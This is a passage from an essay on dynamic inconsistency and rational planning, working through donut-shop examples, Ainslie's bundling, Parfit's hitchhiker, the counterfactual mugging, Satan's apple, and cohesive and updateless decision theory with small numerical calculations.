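Bratman's condition works best in a case by Warren Quinn, where the planner's preferences never change. A man wears a device that runs electric current through his body, with settings numbered 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to take the money and move up. If he always does so, he ends up in excruciating pain and would gladly give up all the money to be back at 0.

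Bratman's planner decides in advance where to stop and refuses to revise the plan, because it knows it would regret a series of revisions. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that the planner doesn't need a plan. They compare it to someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing will never prevent the writer from finishing, though enough seconds will. The writer only has to stop in good time, even though surfing for another second would be slightly better, and it doesn't matter whether the stopping point was chosen beforehand. In 2020 Tenenbaum developed this into a general theory of rational action, in which people with long projects may do something other than what is best at the moment and must use that permission often enough.

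This account explains the memo well, along with the many small delays that add up in procrastination. It explains the shop door less well, because there a single choice decides whether the planner eats the donut or the dinner, and there is no series of other chances to resist.

### Not reconsidering

Both Gauthier and Bratman try to give the self at the shop door a reason to prefer walking on. Richard Holton is more interested in whether that self should weigh the options at all. He argued in 1999 that weakness of will is a failure of resolve and need not involve acting against one's better judgement. On his account, a resolution is an intention we form to withstand desires we expect to have later. It works only if we don't reconsider it whenever those desires appear. A resolute person walks past the shop without comparing 7 with 6, because the comparison favours the donut.

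A program could do this by storing its plan at the start and looking up the next act, instead of calling `choose` again at the door. But then it can't use what it learns on the way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the café is closed, and a notice at the shop door will say so. A planner that never reconsiders will walk on to a closed café one time in ten, so its short route is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. One that reconsiders only if the café is closed gets a donut on those evenings, so its short route is worth 3.6 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 3.95. The sophisticated planner gets at most 3.5, by taking the short route and always buying the donut.

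A useful resolution has to give way to new information but not to appetite, and the two can be hard to tell apart. At the shop door, the planner might notice that tonight's donuts smell unusually good. If a donut is worth more than 8, even the planner's earlier self would have wanted to stop for it, since 8/2 equals the 4 it expected from dinner. But someone who wants a donut and is standing outside the shop is a poor judge of whether it is worth 7 or 9, and Holton's view gives them a good reason to distrust their judgement. It doesn't help a person who sees clearly that the donut is worth 7, knows that they would prefer it to the dinner, and wonders why they shouldn't reconsider.

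### Changing the preferences or acting against them

Defenders of sophisticated choice reply with a dilemma. Either the resolution changes what the later self prefers, or it doesn't.

Suppose the planner dislikes breaking resolutions. If this dislike lowers the donut's value at the shop door by more than 1, the planner will prefer the dinner, so it can take the short route and get the full 4. A sophisticated planner with the same dislike would do the same, because it predicts that it will walk on. The planner keeps separability and gains a commitment device without losing any value. Hammond explicitly allows for this, saying that if a resolution matters, we should count it and whether the person honours it among the consequences. Robert Nozick's proposal that acts can have symbolic value works in a similar way. A person might see tonight's donut as standing for a life of overeating, and so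 like it less.

If the resolution doesn't change the later self's preferences, the planner has to take a dinner worth 6 when it could have a donut worth 7. The critic calls this a mistake and says we have been given no reason why a rational agent would make it.

Gauthier and McClennen think it is sometimes rational to act against one's current preferences. Bratman originally agreed, but in work from 2014 and 2018 he moved towards the other side of the dilemma, suggesting that when rationality calls for sticking to a plan we no longer prefer, there may also be rational pressure to change our preferences. This removes the conflict between the act and the preference, but he still has to explain where the pressure comes from if the self at the door has made no error in ranking the donut first.

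Strotz had already described both kinds of people and attributed the difference to upbringing. He supposed that most of us are born valuing the near future too highly and learn thrift from our parents and from social pressure. In some people this training changes their tastes, so that they come to discount exponentially. Others learn only to behave as if they did, and they occasionally act on their original preferences in "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

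Under Hammond's axioms, these two people are equally rational as long as the second never lapses. Someone who always wants the donut but always chooses the dinner, wherever the evening starts, behaves as if they had a single ranking. Anthony DiGiovanni made a related point in a comment on Grilo (2026), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, an online summary of Hammond's 1988 theorem. He argued that the theorem concerns how we can represent an agent's behaviour and doesn't settle how the agent should deliberate. So it leaves open whether a person should become consistent by changing their preferences or by resisting them.

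In a 2023 book, Andreou gives a more modest answer than Gauthier or Bratman. She argues that rationality requires us to avoid self-defeating behaviour, and that it favours our earlier intentions only when we must keep them to avoid such behaviour. Suppose we call behaviour self-defeating if some alternative would have been better for one of the person's selves and worse for none. Someone who has bought a gym membership then has to exercise, because going home would mean having paid for nothing. Buying the donut at the shop door isn't self-defeating, since the self there gets 7 and would get less from any alternative, so the planner has no obligation to walk on. But a planner that foresees this will take the long route, and lose 0.25 to reach a dinner that it could have had without the detour.

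## Is it better to choose a policy than to choose act by act?

The best policy is never worse than the outcome of choosing act by act, according to the planner's ranking at the start. The 0.25 that the sophisticated planner loses on the long route is an example.

### A short proof and its limits

Let V₀(π) be the value that the self at step 0 gives to a policy π, and let π* be a policy with the highest such value. A planner that chooses act by act would still do something in every situation it could reach, and the list of what it would do is itself a policy, π′. Since no policy has a higher value than π*, V₀(π*) is at least as high as V₀(π′). This holds for any discount function and for both naive and sophisticated planners. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it gives an average of the values of several policies, which can't be higher than the highest of them.

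The two values are equal exactly when π′ is one of the best policies. This always holds for a noise-free planner whose later selves rank the remaining options as its first self does, and it can also hold for a hyperbolic discounter. If the café dinner is worth c instead of 12, the sophisticated planner does as well as the best policy when c is below 10.5 or above 14, where the ranking doesn't reverse. Between those values, its loss rises with c until it reaches 0.25, the utility lost by taking the detour, and then stays at 0.25. The naive planner's loss keeps rising, to almost 1.17 as c approaches 14.

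The proof assumes that the world responds only to what the planner does. If someone at the start gave a coffee worth 1 to anyone who hadn't settled on a policy, the sophisticated planner would end up with 4.75 and the policy chooser with 4.

It also leaves open whether the planner can follow the best policy. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all the plans. He calls it rationally implementable if, at each point, the agent could rationally do what the plan specifies. The plan to take the short route and walk past the donuts is choosable at the start, but not implementable for someone who acts on their current ranking at the shop door. The self at the door can repeat the proof with its own ranking in place of V₀ and conclude that the best policy is to buy the donut.

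### Choosing a whole series at once

A person who passes the same shop regularly may have another reason to walk on. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that people resist temptation by treating one choice as standing for a series of similar ones. Suppose the choice at the shop door, between 7 now and 12 a step later, recurs every three steps. With k = 1, the self at the first door values the donuts at 7, 7/4 and 7/7, and the dinners at 12/2, 12/5 and 12/8.

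| Evenings counted together | Donut every time | Dinner every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 8.75 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 9.9 |

Tonight the donut is better by 1, but the dinner is better by 0.65 on the second evening and by 0.5 on the third, for a total of 1.15, which outweighs tonight's margin. Under exponential discounting, each later evening would be a scaled-down copy of the first, so adding more evenings could never change the ranking.

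But the table leaves out the option of buying the donut tonight and having the dinner on the other two evenings, which is worth 7 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 10.9. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, acknowledges that a plan with an exception for the present choice always beats one without. A rule that groups the choices is therefore not enough, and something also has to stop the person from making tonight an exception.

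He answers that people predict their own future behaviour from what they do now. If I eat the chocolate today, I have less reason to believe I'll keep to my diet, and I lose part of what I expected to gain from it. He calls this resolve, and distinguishes it from suppression, which means keeping one's attention off the temptation. He compares resolve to a legislator saving an unpopular measure by attaching it to a more popular bill, and suppression to saving it by not letting its opponents speak. He classes Holton's advice not to reconsider as suppression, which he thinks can't sustain an intention for long.

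### When past conduct becomes part of the state

In the program for the dinner example, tonight's choice can't set a precedent. When the planner reaches the shop again, it calls `choose('shop door', 0)`, which returns the same answer whatever the planner did last time. Each self therefore treats the later choices as fixed and compares 7 with 6.

We can change this by adding a record to the state, so that the planner arrives at either "shop door, rule kept" or "shop door, rule broken". Suppose every self walks on if the record is clean and buys the donut if it isn't. If the rule has been broken, a self can't do better than buying, because later selves will buy donuts whatever it does. A self with a clean record chooses between a series of dinners and a series of donuts, and can no longer have the donut tonight and dinners afterwards.

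This works only if the series has no known last evening. On a known last evening, the person has no reason to keep a clean record, so they buy the donut. That removes the reason to hold out the evening before, and so on back to the first evening, as happened with the ticket-holder's patience. If each evening instead has some fixed chance of being followed by another, the clean record is worth keeping when that chance is above about 69 per cent.

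Keeping a record doesn't guarantee that a person will follow the rule. Buying the donut every evening, whatever the record, is also an intrapersonal equilibrium, so this is another problem with several answers. A person who has broken the rule would also like to wipe the record and start again tomorrow. If they can always do that, a lapse doesn't affect their later choices, so the rule doesn't deter it.

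*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) explains why a lapse might be hard to undo. In its model, people don't know exactly how strong their willpower is and don't accurately remember how they felt when they made past choices, so they have to judge themselves by what they did. If they remembered exactly how strong a craving was, they would learn nothing new from a lapse.

For example, suppose a person thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they are strong-willed. Strong-willed people buy the donut on one visit in ten, and weak-willed people on seven in ten. In the dinner example, the short route is then worth 3.95 to a strong-willed person and 3.65 to a weak-willed one. This averages 3.83, so the person takes the short route at first. If they give in, the chance that they are strong-willed falls to 18 per cent. The short route is then worth only 3.70, and next time they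 take the long one. If they had resisted, the chance would have risen to 82 per cent. Here, losing faith in oneself leads only to a detour, but Bénabou and Tirole are thinking of someone who takes one drink and concludes that they are a hopeless alcoholic.

Their model also predicts that people can become too strict with themselves. Someone who has little confidence in their willpower and can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse may treat even trivial choices as tests. This person may work or save compulsively and so seem to care too much about the future. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson in which about a quarter of people chose a prize such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash worth at least as much. Many explained that they would only have spent the money on things like rent.

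It has been difficult to show that people bundle choices. Bénabou and Tirole relied on a 2001 experiment by Kirby and Guastello, but *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) found its design too flawed to support any conclusion. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues ran their own experiment with real money, comparing choices that belonged to a series with choices that didn't, and found strong evidence of bundling when the conditions allowed it. This supports the arithmetic in the table. It's weaker evidence that people keep rules in everyday life because they fear setting a precedent, and Ainslie admits that self-prediction is hard to observe in a laboratory.

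### A driver who simulates the later self

The case for policies doesn't depend on changing preferences. In an example of Parfit's, a hitchhiker is stranded in the desert without any cash. A driver who is good at reading people offers a lift to town, but only if the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. Nobody can enforce the payment. Suppose that the rescue is worth 100 and the payment costs 1, with no discounting. We can write the driver as a program that runs the later self to see what it would do:

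```
var trip = function(inTown) {
  var lift = (inTown() === 'pay')
  if (lift) {
    return inTown() === 'pay' ? 99 : 100
  } else {
    return 0
  }
}
```

The argument `inTown` is the hitchhiker's later self, a function that returns either 'pay' or 'keep'. The driver calls it on the second line, and the hitchhiker calls it again on the fourth, after reaching town.

A hitchhiker who chooses act by act would compare 99 for paying with 100 for keeping the money on arrival, and would keep it. The driver's call therefore returns 'keep', the driver leaves without them, and `trip` returns 0. A hitchhiker who chooses a policy compares whole runs of `trip`, which return 99 if the policy is to pay and 0 if it is to keep the money. No run returns 100, because the driver's call and the call on arrival return the same answer.

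Paying can be the better policy even if the driver sometimes predicts wrongly. If the driver predicts correctly with probability r, paying is worth 99r and keeping the money is worth 100(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above about 0.503.

The values here are the same as in the toxin puzzle, and the hitchhiker prefers 100 to 99 to 0 throughout. Only their information changes. In the desert, they don't know whether they will get a lift. Once in town, they know they got one, so paying seems pointless.

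The later self could have a reason to pay if the driver's simulation were so good that the self in it couldn't tell whether it was really in town. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be in town or in the simulation. Paying costs it 1 if it is in town but secures a rescue worth 99 for the real hitchhiker if it is in the simulation, so it should pay if it cares about that person. The argument depends on that concern, and on the driver running something close to a copy instead of reading the hitchhiker's face.

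The conflict is sharper in a variation of this case. Someone who can reliably predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin and asks you for 100 dollars if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they give you 10,000 dollars, provided they predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 dollars on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses you 100 dollars and gains you nothing. The hitchhiker who pays has at least been rescued, but here you would have benefited only if the coin had landed heads.

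### Is commitment a resource or a part of rationality?

Both sides agree that it would be good to be able to bind oneself in such cases, but they disagree about whether a rational agent who can't has made a mistake.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, say no. They imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden. Suppose she is certain her choice about one piece won't affect her choices about the others. Then, whatever else she does, taking piece 1 is better than refusing it, because a single piece never makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

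If the whole apple is worth 1 and expulsion −10, Eve, choosing piece by piece, takes them all and ends up with −9. She could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or nearly 1 by taking only the first hundred. Her preferences never change, and she learns nothing along the way. There is no best policy, since she could always take one more piece, but many policies are better than choosing piece by piece.

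Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve has made no mistake, because each of her choices was rational and they think there is nothing else to judge. Agents like her are "liable to be punished, not for their irrationality", but for being unable to bind themselves. They compare her to an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom advises on one piece. Advisor 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. But they think someone who can bind themselves, for instance by forming a plan that they will follow without thinking, would be irrational not to do so when it helps.

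Eve would need a very reliable form of commitment. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if she resolved to refuse every piece but had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing each time, she would still almost certainly take infinitely many. The person outside the donut shop doesn't need such reliable commitment, because an occasional donut doesn't cancel the benefit of the other dinners.

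Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this excuse is too broad. An agent who can bind themselves faces a different decision problem, with more options, and doing well there doesn't make the result in the original problem any less bad. Similarly, the fact that omniscient agents never receive a theory's bad advice wouldn't excuse that advice. Meacham accepts that a theory has an excuse if no rule could avoid the bad result without binding, but some rules do avoid it, and he describes one.

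In what he calls cohesive decision theory, a strategy specifies an act for every decision problem the agent could face. The value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

The sum is over possible worlds w. The function iu gives the agent's initial utilities, and ic(w : S) is how likely the agent initially believes w to be if it follows S. The agent performs the act that the best strategy specifies for its present situation, so in effect it does what it would have bound itself to do. It needs no earlier plan or special willpower, because following the best strategy is its rule for choosing now.

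Updateless decision theory, which developed mainly in online discussions, uses a similar rule. The agent picks the policy that looks best given its beliefs before any observations, then takes the action that policy specifies for what it has observed. The online introduction *Updateless Decision Theory* presents it as a solution to dynamic inconsistency and uses hyperbolic discounting as its example. An updateless agent pays the driver and also pays the 100 dollars when the coin lands tails.

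Critics of such theories don't accept that the agents who do best are the most rational. Schwarz gives the example of Twinky and her clone, who are both under arrest. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so if both are rational, they confess and get five years each. If both were irrational enough to stay silent, they would get only one year each. Likewise, the driver may simply be rewarding people who will later act irrationally, as in the argument about Moe's drug.

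Some of this dispute is about what to call rational. Someone who writes the planner's program at the start, and shares its values at that point, has no reason to choose the version that gets left in the desert. Arntzenius and his co-authors can agree, and would describe choosing the other version as giving the planner a useful ability.

### Whose policy should count?

The proof ranks policies by the preferences of the starting self, but the choice of starting point is arbitrary. The table shows how three selves rank the policies for the recurring temptation, each counting only what is still to come. There are three evenings, and the starting self is one step before the first shop door.

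| Policy | Start | First door | Second door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut every evening | 5.78 | 9.75 | 8.75 |
| Dinner every evening | 7.33 | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Donut on the first evening only | 6.83 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| Donut on the second evening only | 6.73 | 9.25 | 9.4 |

At the start, the planner wants dinner every evening, but at each door it wants a donut that evening and dinner on the others. For a planner switched on at the second door, the best policy therefore includes a donut there. A resolute planner that started earlier would skip that donut, even though both planners face the same future.

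Meacham says that an agent's first beliefs have no better claim to guide its choices than its last ones, and prefers to use the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. This gives a standpoint that doesn't depend on the date. A discounter has no equivalent standpoint for ranking outcomes, because its ranking always gives most weight to whatever is near the time of judging. The closest thing is O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run utility, but some of the person's actual selves would reject it.

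Meacham also describes a version of his theory that keeps the agent's initial beliefs but uses its current utilities. If we treat a discounter's changing ranking as a change in utilities, an agent following this version pays the driver, at least if its strategy counts as evidence of what the driver will predict. In the dinner example, though, the agent behaves like the naive planner, because it judges strategies afresh at each step by its current ranking. So the rule fixes the problem with information but not the problem with preferences. Meacham seems to regard these as different problems, since he doesn't count it against a decision rule if an agent whose values will change would rather follow another one.

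Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues in *Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency* (2022) that the two approaches are closer than they look. Before the coin toss, a person cares about both selves they might become, in proportion to how likely each one is. After seeing tails, they care only about the self they turned out to be. Christiano describes this as a change in preferences, and thinks most of what people call updateless behaviour is about keeping one's preferences consistent. In his view, the self that sees tails should pay if it still cares about the self that would have seen heads. If it has stopped caring, no decision theory can show that it has made a mistake, though its earlier self would have had good reason to prevent the change.

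On this view, selves who do disagree should treat each other roughly as they treat other people with different values. The selves at the shop doors could then reach a bargain, but only over a series longer than three evenings, as with Ainslie's rule. With three evenings, the self at the first door prefers dinner every evening (9.9) to donuts every evening (9.75), and would agree to give up its donut if the others gave up theirs. But the self at the second door prefers donuts every evening, by 8.75 to 8.4, so it has no reason to agree.

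Others deny that an earlier self's policy has any authority. DiGiovanni rejects dynamic consistency as a requirement of rationality, drawing on Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, according to which a person at different times is no more a single decision maker than several different people are. On this view, the self at the shop door owes the self at the start no more than it would owe a stranger. It can still be rational for the earlier self to bind the later one, and DiGiovanni adds that an agent can do well by this standard without believing in it.

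According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inconsistent choices might be inevitable for a person so fragmented over time that they had no lasting concerns. The puzzle arises for people who do have a lasting concern, such as their health, that their own choices serve badly. Time-slice rationality fits the fragmented person better than it fits someone who passes the shop every evening and, most evenings, is bothered by what they have been eating.

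### Policies made in ignorance

A planner that chooses a policy early does so when it knows least. This isn't a problem for information the planner expects, because the policy can specify an act for each case. Meacham's strategies, for example, specify different acts for different beliefs, so what the agent has learned still affects what it does.

The agent never corrects the beliefs it uses to compare strategies. Suppose a stranger tells you about the coin toss, says that it landed tails and asks for 100 dollars. The stranger is honest with probability p, and otherwise is a fraud who always says tails. A policy of paying is worth 4,950p − 100(1 − p), which is positive if p is more than about 2 per cent. An updateless agent with an initial belief of 3 per cent therefore pays, even though hearing "tails" makes fraud more likely. If 3 per cent was a foolish estimate to start with, the rule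 gives the agent no way to find out.

Planners also overlook possibilities, and the earlier they commit to a strategy, the fewer they have considered. *Open-minded updatelessness* gives the example of someone who discovers a rule they didn't know about in the middle of a board game. It proposes that an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should revise its initial beliefs to include it, then use those revised beliefs to reassess its commitment.

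In the dinner example, this leads to the same test as for unusually good donuts. If a noodle shop the planner had never considered has opened next to the donut shop, the planner should stop there only if the noodles are worth more than 8, because its earlier self would otherwise have chosen the dinner.

The planner can also be wrong about whether it will follow the policy. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but thinks she will probably drink if she goes. Under his cohesive rules, she should go, because the rules compare strategies on the assumption that she will follow them, and the best strategy is to go and not drink. He lists this as one of the counterintuitive consequences of his proposal.

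At the start of the dinner example, a planner with an even chance of giving in at the shop door values the short route at (4 + 3.5)/2 = 3.75, the same as the long route. If it is more likely than not to give in, it does better to treat its later choice as given and take the long route.
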